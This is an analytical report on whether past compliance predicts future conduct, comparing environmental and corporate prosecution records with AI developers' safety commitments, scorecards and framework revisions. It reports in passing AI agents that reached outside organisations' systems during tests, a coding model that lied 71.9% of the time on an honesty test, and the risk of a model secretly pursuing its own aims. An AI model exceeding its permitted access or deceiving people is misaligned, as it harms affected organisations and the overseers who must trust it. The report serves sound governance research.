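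Such a large reward could tempt a facility to confess a trivial violation to keep inspectors away from a serious one. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies confessed with those regulators detected, and questioned the EPA's claim that the policy was a success. By Stafford's account of their figures, more than 90% of the confessed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that some of these confessions might be "red herrings".

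Even a facility with nothing else to hide might confess mainly to minor faults, such as missing forms. Missing forms are cheap to find and correct, and skipping them usually saves little money, so the EPA can waive nearly the whole fine. But a facility that confessed to running for years without expensive pollution controls would still owe everything it had saved.

Stafford's results show that facilities could benefit from confessing strategically, but not that any did so. Only about five in 10,000 facilities confessed in 2001, so few could have benefited. She warns that strategic confessions could increase significantly if the EPA advertised the reward to encourage more facilities to confess.

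Stafford's theoretical paper, *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, distinguishes deliberate violations, such as running without controls to save money, from inadvertent ones, such as a spill. In her model, promising lighter enforcement to facilities that confess leads them to find, repair and report more inadvertent violations. The promise can also encourage deliberate compliance, but under reasonable conditions confessing replaces deliberate compliance instead. For a closely watched factory, confessing to spills might be a cheaper way to escape scrutiny than installing pollution controls.

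A regulator can limit this by lowering the fine for a confessed violation without changing the inspection schedule. Fewer companies might then confess, but each confession would be better evidence that the company had nothing worse to hide.

### Watching works better than warning

Once a company has made its pledge and received its discount, it may publish an audit manual, appoint a compliance officer and send the EPA a letter describing both, while the plant runs as before. Sociologists use the term decoupling when an organization shows outsiders a formal policy but does not follow it in practice. Decoupling does not require a plan to deceive, because head office may believe in the manual while plant managers, who have production targets to meet, never open it.

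*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which companies carried out their pledges to police themselves, using hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, facilities that had made this pledge complied better when regulators watched them closely. Facilities that started policing themselves only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve.

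Because surveillance mattered, these facilities seem to have resembled Watchful, the hypothetical developer that behaved well when it expected detection. But a company that responded only to incentives should also have taken the EPA's threats seriously, and the threatened facilities did not do better.

Short's explanation is that threats lead companies to try to outwit the regulator, whereas a voluntary programme needs some people who want to do the right thing. Another explanation is that the threat changed who made the pledge. Facilities that came forward without a threat were more likely to have managers who believed in the checks. Once the EPA threatened punishment, unwilling facilities had a reason to make the same pledge, and they did as little as they could afterwards. In that case, the threat made the pledge a less reliable sign of how a facility would behave, without harming anyone's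 motives.

Inspections might also help managers who already want to comply. A plant's environmental manager can use an expected inspection to persuade the production manager to close a line for repairs. If so, the plant's good conduct depends on both her commitment and the expected inspection.

In the 2008 study, facilities with clean records had 23% fewer inspections after they confessed, yet they had fewer accidental releases over the following years. If they had been careful only because of inspectors, releases should have increased. This is some evidence for a lasting disposition to be careful, or at least for habits that outlast the attention that produced them. However, the facilities still received more than three quarters of the usual inspections, and a ruptured tank is expensive even if no inspector learns of it. Nobody has tested what these facilities would do without inspections.

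AI developers have made many voluntary commitments, some while governments were considering binding rules. The air pollution results suggest asking, for each commitment, whether the developer made it before facing any threat and whether anyone has since checked the developer's conduct.

### Promises to prosecutors

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company but suspend it, usually for about three years. In return, the company accepts a written account of what it did, pays a penalty, and agrees to cooperate and improve its controls. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge at the end of that period. Otherwise, they can take the company to court and use its admissions against it. A non-prosecution agreement has similar terms, but prosecutors file no charge.

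Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that regulators in many fields now require companies to audit themselves as part of a settlement, and that according to her research this doesn't help. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental matters for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, added that self-audits need the support of senior managers, which is harder to obtain "at gunpoint". The research concerned air pollution, though, and prosecutors can make stronger threats than the EPA can, because a company convicted of a crime can lose its government contracts.

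Prosecutors usually decide whether a company has broken its agreement with them. A record with no declared breach may therefore mean the company reformed, the prosecutors didn't look closely, or they preferred to avoid a trial.

### Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It accused two of the company's technical pilots of deceiving the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The department suspended the charge for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing reported on its own progress, without an independent monitor.

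On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the department told a federal court in Texas that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further fine and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to the court's limited say in supervising the company.

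The department changed course in May 2025 and agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest. Relatives of the crash victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision.

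In December 2023, Boeing's record showed almost three years of supervision and no declared breach. Much of that record came from Boeing. In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that the company had never fulfilled its central promise. If the department was right, this was a case of decoupling, in which a company reports a compliance programme that it has not sufficiently put into practice. No court has tested the accusation at trial.

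Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department concerned fraud, and a badly assembled aircraft is not necessarily evidence of fraud, so the blown-out panel was not itself the breach. But the accident brought investigators into Boeing's factories and put pressure on the department, which still had several months to decide whether the company had complied with the agreement. If the panel had held for another year, the department might have found the same failings, or it might have dropped the charge on schedule.

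The Justice Department accused Boeing of breaking one agreement, then made another with the company without a conviction. An opportunistic company that expected the same treatment would have less reason to keep its promises than the written terms suggest.

### Ericsson

In December 2019 Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to pay more than $1 billion and accept a monitor to settle US charges over bribery in several countries. The Justice Department suspended prosecution for three years. In October 2021 the department notified Ericsson that it had broken the agreement by failing to hand over documents and information. Ericsson pleaded guilty in March 2023 and agreed to pay about $207 million more. Prosecutors said the company had not truthfully disclosed everything it knew about schemes in Djibouti and China, or about possible misconduct in Iraq.

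Ericsson's breach concerned what it told prosecutors about its past conduct, not new bribery. A company can carry out the reforms it promised while breaking its promise to be candid, and a monitor whose job is to improve the company's controls may see only the reforms. A record that reports candor and reform separately would be more useful to a later regulator, especially if that regulator depends on the company's own incident reports.

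### How often companies offend again

The Boeing and Ericsson cases are famous because the agreements failed, so they can't show how often such agreements fail. One relevant figure comes from Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, who said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had previously settled with the Justice Department.

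The 10% to 20% figure is the share of offenders that had a past settlement. It is not the reoffending rate, which is the share of companies with a past settlement that offended again. Suppose prosecutors settle with 100 companies over five years, and 15 of them have settled before. The reoffending rate would be 10% if 150 companies had earlier settlements, but 3% if 500 did.

Whether a past settlement predicts another offence also depends on how often other companies offend. Suppose the other 85 settlements involved companies from a group of 10,000 with no earlier settlement, a rate of 0.85%. If 150 companies had settled before, they would be about 12 times as likely to offend as companies in that group. If 500 had, they would be about three and a half times as likely. In either case, most companies that had settled before would have no known later offence.

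Some of the extra risk would reflect size. A multinational with 200,000 employees has far more opportunities for bribery or fraud than a firm with 500, before and after any settlement. Agreements also often require companies to report new misconduct, so prosecutors may detect more of it. But the figure excludes civil settlements and undetected misconduct, so it could also understate how often companies reoffend.

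Simpson and colleagues' study of water pollution and Fan and colleagues' study of workplace safety support the general idea that past violators are more likely to violate again, but neither study followed companies through an agreement with prosecutors.

In September 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to give less weight to criminal settlements reached more than ten years before the new misconduct, and to civil settlements more than five years old. The department set these limits as a matter of policy and did not estimate them from data. They may not suit every company, since a company can replace its whole management in ten years or keep the same sales methods for thirty.

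### What anyone knows about monitors

Prosecutors hope that a monitor will notice if a company's practices don't match its policies before the agreement ends, and will leave the company with controls that last. The evidence that monitors achieve this consists mostly of individual cases and the opinions of people who have worked in or with monitored companies. In 2009 the GAO reported that the Justice Department had no way to measure whether its deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, only some of which involve monitors, led companies to reform.

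Monitors' reports are usually confidential, so researchers can seldom check whether a monitor's warnings predicted later offences. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a monitor's report on the bank HSBC could stay sealed. Confidentiality may, however, encourage employees to speak openly.

Comparing companies with and without monitors would mislead, since prosecutors tend to appoint monitors where a company's controls are weak or untested. Suppose 20% of those companies would offend again without a monitor, and monitors reduce this to 15%. If 10% of the companies that were not assigned monitors offend again, the monitored companies will look worse even though the monitors prevented a quarter of their repeat offences.

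A better test would compare similar companies whose monitors left at different times for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. The Justice Department reviewed its existing monitors in 2025 and ended some appointments early. This could eventually provide such a comparison, unless the department released the companies that had made the most progress. Each group would have only a handful of companies, so a single new offence could reverse the result.

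## What the record of AI developers shows so far

Researchers have scored what AI developers publish about themselves, and watchdog groups have compared some of the developers' promises with what the developers released. Nobody has yet followed developers for years after a promise, as Toffel and Short followed factories.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting their model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

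In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping close to the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. The researchers looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

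The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, each with at least 60%.

Companies did worst on model weight security, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Wang and colleagues also note that this commitment suits some signatories poorly because they largely do not develop models. Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

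*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their flagship model's weights, a better result than in the earlier scorecard. Although the two scorecards covered different groups of companies, the researchers attribute the improvement to new disclosures that their index had prompted. Some companies may only have described security measures they already had, so the higher scores do not show that the industry became much safer within a year.

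The White House scores also cannot show whether signing changed any company's conduct, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models and published the results even if it had not promised the government anything.

### Promises that are hard to break

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, so they should be easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible for them.

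Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for AI companies, which have been managing these risks for only a few years. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The wording of the frameworks matters more for prediction than their scores. In many of them, the company says it "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that have no measurable definition. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and several judge risk partly by what their competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it kept its word.

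Vague promises also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer promises ten specific tests before each release and runs nine. Another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. The first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't, so the less careful company has the cleaner record.

Internal checks could fill part of this gap, but the companies promise few of them in their frameworks. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on the use of internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores are based only on what the companies wrote down. A company may have a good internal auditor whom its framework does not mention, and staff may ignore even an impressive framework.

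### GPT-5.3-Codex and other disputed releases

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

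On this account, the "High" classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the standard the framework required.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous. This account of OpenAI's reply comes from its accuser, so it may not present OpenAI's strongest case.

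The dispute is over whether a high cybersecurity rating was enough by itself for the promise to apply. If it was, OpenAI broke its promise even if the model never did any harm. If autonomy was also required, the promise depended on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure, so neither the company nor its critics could show with much confidence whether it applied.

By OpenAI's own account, its rule could be read in two ways, and it released the model under the less demanding reading. Whoever is right about the release, that is some evidence of how OpenAI will treat its next unclear rule, though it is only one case.

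Gallagher describes two similar disputes. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the Midas Project came to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

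In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

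Three companies have each been accused of a violation and none has admitted one, so a researcher's count would depend on whether it included allegations. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

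Outsiders could easily challenge xAI because it had published an exact threshold and a score to compare with it. If it had promised only to release "sufficiently honest" models, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 would not have counted against it.

### Whether scores last between editions

Two scorecards have been published several times, so we can check whether a company's score stays stable. A score that varies widely between editions is unlikely to predict conduct years later. A stable score might, but it could also reflect only a habit of publishing documents.

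The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100 on what it discloses about how it builds, tests and distributes its main model. Six companies appear in all three editions so far.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

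The order of these companies largely reversed between 2023 and 2025. Meta fell from first to last, and OpenAI from second to second-last. Wan and colleagues give slightly different 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but these would not change the order.

The rank correlation between the six companies' 2023 and 2025 scores is −0.66, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because random orders of six companies would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in six. But the figures don't support using a 2023 score to predict a 2025 one.

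Part of the change came from the index itself. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, when the researchers added 55 new ones and made others stricter. They had also changed how they gathered information, from searching for public documents in 2023 to asking companies to submit reports in 2024. The companies then revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic's report was among those the researchers had to prepare themselves, which scored on average about half as much as those the companies wrote.

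However, some companies became less open. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

Careless scoring is an unlikely cause of the swings. In 2025 two members of the team scored every question separately and agreed 89% of the time, while two people guessing at random with the same average score would agree about half the time. The effort companies put into responding made more difference. After the first round of scoring, the researchers let companies comment and supply further information, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. A company can therefore raise its score considerably by assigning an employee to answer the researchers' questions, without changing how it develops models.

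The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored in the middle of the ranking, from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest places but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, their scores reflect how they respond to being ranked, and might fall if the ranking stopped.

A scorecard that covers safety more directly has produced steadier results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Eight of the companies were also in the winter 2025 edition.

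| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

The rank correlation between these two sets of grades is about 0.8. Most of it comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that this gap was already growing in the winter edition. The order of the other companies was less stable, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

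The two editions are far from independent measurements. They appeared about seven months apart and share 35 indicators, and the panel had only one new member. The same experts reading many of the same documents will tend to repeat their grades.

Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views. They include whether a company returned the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so part of its fall may reflect missing information.

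Scorecards sometimes disagree about the same company. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the latest Safety Index, but fifth among the six companies that have been in every transparency index. The scorecards differ in date and topic, and the transparency index includes matters such as energy use that have little to do with whether a company keeps its safety promises. Agreement between scorecards is also less impressive than it looks, because some share evidence, methods or authors. SaferAI, which produced the assessment of safety frameworks, gave its evidence to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Safety Index. The White House study copied its method from the first transparency index and shares two authors with the latest one.

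### Scores and the incidents of 2026

Testing whether a scorecard predicts companies' conduct requires comparing its scores with what they did later. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating computers, had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI also paused some of its training. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades for the companies did not reflect these disclosures.

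These two companies had the best grades of the eight in the table. Two companies picked at random would be the top two only one time in 28. Someone who looked only at the grades and these two companies' incidents might therefore conclude that good grades predict trouble.

Two other explanations are much more plausible. Companies with the most capable agents, and those that test them most, have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Companies that look for incidents and report them also appear to have more. Suppose one developer runs 100,000 tests with its agents, has ten break-ins and reports nine. Another runs 5,000 tests, has five break-ins and reports one. The first has nine incidents on its record and the second has one, although the second had ten times as many break-ins per test.

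When a company is more open, it scores higher on scorecards based on disclosure, and outsiders also hear about more of its incidents. Higher scores would then seem to predict more incidents even if they had no connection with how carefully the company worked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges part of this problem, saying that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has difficulty distinguishing a company that discloses little from one that does little.

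How soon a company disclosed an incident would be a fairer comparison, but the result depends on when the delay is counted from. A company with poor logs might discover a break-in after two months and report it the next day. Another might notice within an hour and investigate for two weeks before telling anyone. The first company looks better only if the delay is counted from discovery. A researcher would also need to know whether the affected organisation had already made the incident public, because disclosing it after that is weak evidence of candour.

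A pause in training is also ambiguous. A pause that no regulator demanded is some evidence of caution, because it delays the company's work and costs it money. But companies usually pause because something has gone wrong, and a company that detected no incident would have no reason to pause.

Counting broken pledges can also mislead, because it favors companies that made none. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest grades, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it had no such pledge in one to abandon and would rank above all four by this measure.

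In 2026 the institute added an indicator that covers major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. This makes the index a fuller description of conduct, but harder to test as a forecast. If an incident lowers a company's grade and the dispute over it is still in the news a year later, the grade will appear to have predicted that news. Researchers testing future editions should therefore leave this indicator out of the score.

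### What a real test would need

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers with better scores later behave better. A test would need a later outcome that the scorers had no part in judging.

Serious break-ins by AI agents are a natural outcome to study if researchers can learn of them from someone other than the developer, such as the organisation whose systems were entered. Researchers would have to divide each company's number of incidents by some measure of exposure, such as the hours its agents ran with internet access. Companies do not normally publish such figures, and a company could exaggerate its hours to lower its reported incident rate.

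Serious failures may be too rare to study in this way. Suppose developers with low scores have a serious failure in 20% of years, and those with high scores in 10%. A researcher would need about 200 years of company records in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. The nine companies in the Safety Index would take 44 years to produce enough records for both groups. If the rates were 40% and 10%, seven years would be enough. Both estimates assume that the years at one company are independent, so in practice the test would take longer.

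Smaller lapses would give results sooner. For every major release, a researcher could check whether the company published, on the day the model came out, the evaluations its framework promised. If nine companies each made a major release every 110 days, they would produce about 30 releases a year. Two years of releases would almost be enough to detect the difference between 40% and 10%, though releases by the same company are not independent. The researcher would need to define "release" and "promised evaluation" in advance, because the Deep Think dispute was partly about whether Google had released a new model.

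Such a test would work best for companies with specific frameworks. A company that promised evaluations only "as appropriate" could hardly fail it. To include such companies, the researcher would have to apply one standard to everyone, such as publishing test results for biological and cyber risks. That would measure how careful a company is rather than whether it keeps its promises, and a company can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

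Late or missing evaluations might not predict more serious failures. But if scores could not predict even these smaller lapses, a regulator would have little reason to use the scores to decide which developers need fewer inspections.

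## Whether a record still holds when stakes, rules and people change

Even a successful test on two years of releases would show only that scores predict conduct at similar releases. Every forecast from a compliance record assumes that whatever drives the company's conduct will stay much the same, even if other things change. A developer that moves to a new office will probably test its models as carefully as before, but it may become less careful after a rival releases a much better model, after it rewrites its safety framework, or after it loses the people who insisted on testing.

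### One decision with far more at stake

Psychologists have long disagreed about how consistent people's honesty is from one situation to another. A pupil who never cheats in exams may still lie to his parents, so one act can be a poor guide to another. An average over many acts is a better guide because the peculiarities of each situation partly cancel out, but how much better depends on what is being predicted.

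Suppose that, across many companies, a company's care in one safety decision correlates at 0.2 with its care in any other. Standard test theory then gives the following figures.

| Past decisions in the record | Correlation with one new decision | Correlation with the average of equally many new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

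If any two decisions correlate at *r*, the average of *n* decisions correlates with a single new one at *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This correlation cannot exceed √*r*, or about 0.45 here, however long the record is. A regulator with a long record could therefore forecast quite well which companies will be careless more often over their next hundred decisions, but much less well what one of them will do when deciding whether to release its most dangerous model.

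These figures also assume that the new decision resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other. If its correlation with each old decision is only 0.05, because far more money is involved, a record of 100 decisions will correlate with it at only 0.11. Nobody can look up the correlation for a decision that no company has faced. Relying on these figures may also lead to too much trust, since the opportunist in Sobel's model behaves well until a betrayal is worth enough.

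Without a relevant record, forecasters have to reason from incentives. Some AI safety researchers have done this for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They doubt that a developer would hold back a very powerful model just because it could not make a high-assurance safety case, which would establish that the chance of a catastrophe is very small.

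The case would be hard to make for a model that outperforms the best human experts, because the developer would have to protect the weights from the most capable states and rule out that the model is secretly pursuing its own aims. If such models arrive within a few years, probably no company will be able to do both in time. Waiting could then take many years, and the company could lose its place among the leading developers. Its leaders would probably also think themselves more responsible than their rivals and conclude that the world is safer if they keep competing. No company has firmly committed to waiting, for instance by publicly defining the standard and asking its employees to hold the company to it.

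The forecast applies only if governments do not impose a pause on everyone. Overwhelming evidence of danger might also change some companies' minds. Some of these researchers think a careful company would be wrong to stop alone, so they wouldn't necessarily treat a failure to stop as a sign of bad faith.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, makes a similar forecast. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He has inside knowledge, but the forecast also helps justify the rewrite. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but a company can end that kind of pause once it has fixed a fault, whereas waiting for a high-assurance safety case could take years.

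### How often companies change their promises without saying so

A developer that expects a promise to become hard to keep can change it beforehand. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this change outsiders can learn about from the companies. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with anything the companies had published about their revisions, such as changelogs or announcements. Seven had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

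He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes for which the answer is no.

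Many accounts fall in between, because they mention a group of commitments without explaining what happened to them. Zhu counts such changes as silent under his strict reading but not under his lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
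| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions. It published no account of any of them, so they have no rate, and the average excludes xAI, the least communicative company.

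Across all twelve revisions, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If we also count the 173 new commitments as changes, the share falls to 48%, so the 75% does not prove that the frameworks became laxer overall. One new commitment may matter more than several lost ones, or much less. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

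Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added.

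The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models helped Zhu with the first round and carried out all the checks on it, and no human coded independently of him. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu about which changes companies had announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

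The lenient rate also depended heavily on how coders judged vague accounts. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting changed sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. Companies seem to leave a large share of their changes unexplained, but the exact share is too uncertain to rely on. The study does not include other industries, so AI developers may be no worse than companies elsewhere.

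### What an auditor of the current text would miss

An auditor compares conduct with the standard in force, and may have no reason to notice that last year's standard was stricter. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the framework every six months. In the February 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, and the only explanation in the changelog is that Microsoft was "adjusting" the schedule. An auditor who found one discussion in the following year would correctly record that Microsoft had complied, although the same conduct would have broken the earlier promise.

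Sometimes a company removes the part of its rules that outsiders could check. According to Zhu, in June 2026 xAI replaced the exact honesty limit behind the Grok Code Fast 1 dispute with a general criterion of acceptable risk, without publishing an account of the change.

A framework's version number does not always identify its text. By late March 2025, Meta had changed the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Two auditors could therefore both report that they had checked Meta against version 1.1, yet have used different standards.

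California requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but does not require a list of the commitments changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign yet that the law has made companies more explicit.

An auditor may also be checking the wrong document. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached. If an auditor checked only the framework, Anthropic could drop its strongest promises from the policy without affecting the result. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's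 first three versions, so outsiders cannot check the company's public summary of the changes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu classifies the change as a silent weakening, but Anthropic presented the new version in its changelog as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

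The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy also still required the company to pause training in certain cases until its security was good enough.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, mainly to prevent people with basic technical training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without having established that its models were that dangerous. Announcing the next version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it could introduce these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

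The next level of safeguards would have been far more expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest safeguards are now recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its main reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

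The announcement gives three further reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to establish when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it considered this contrary to the policy's spirit.

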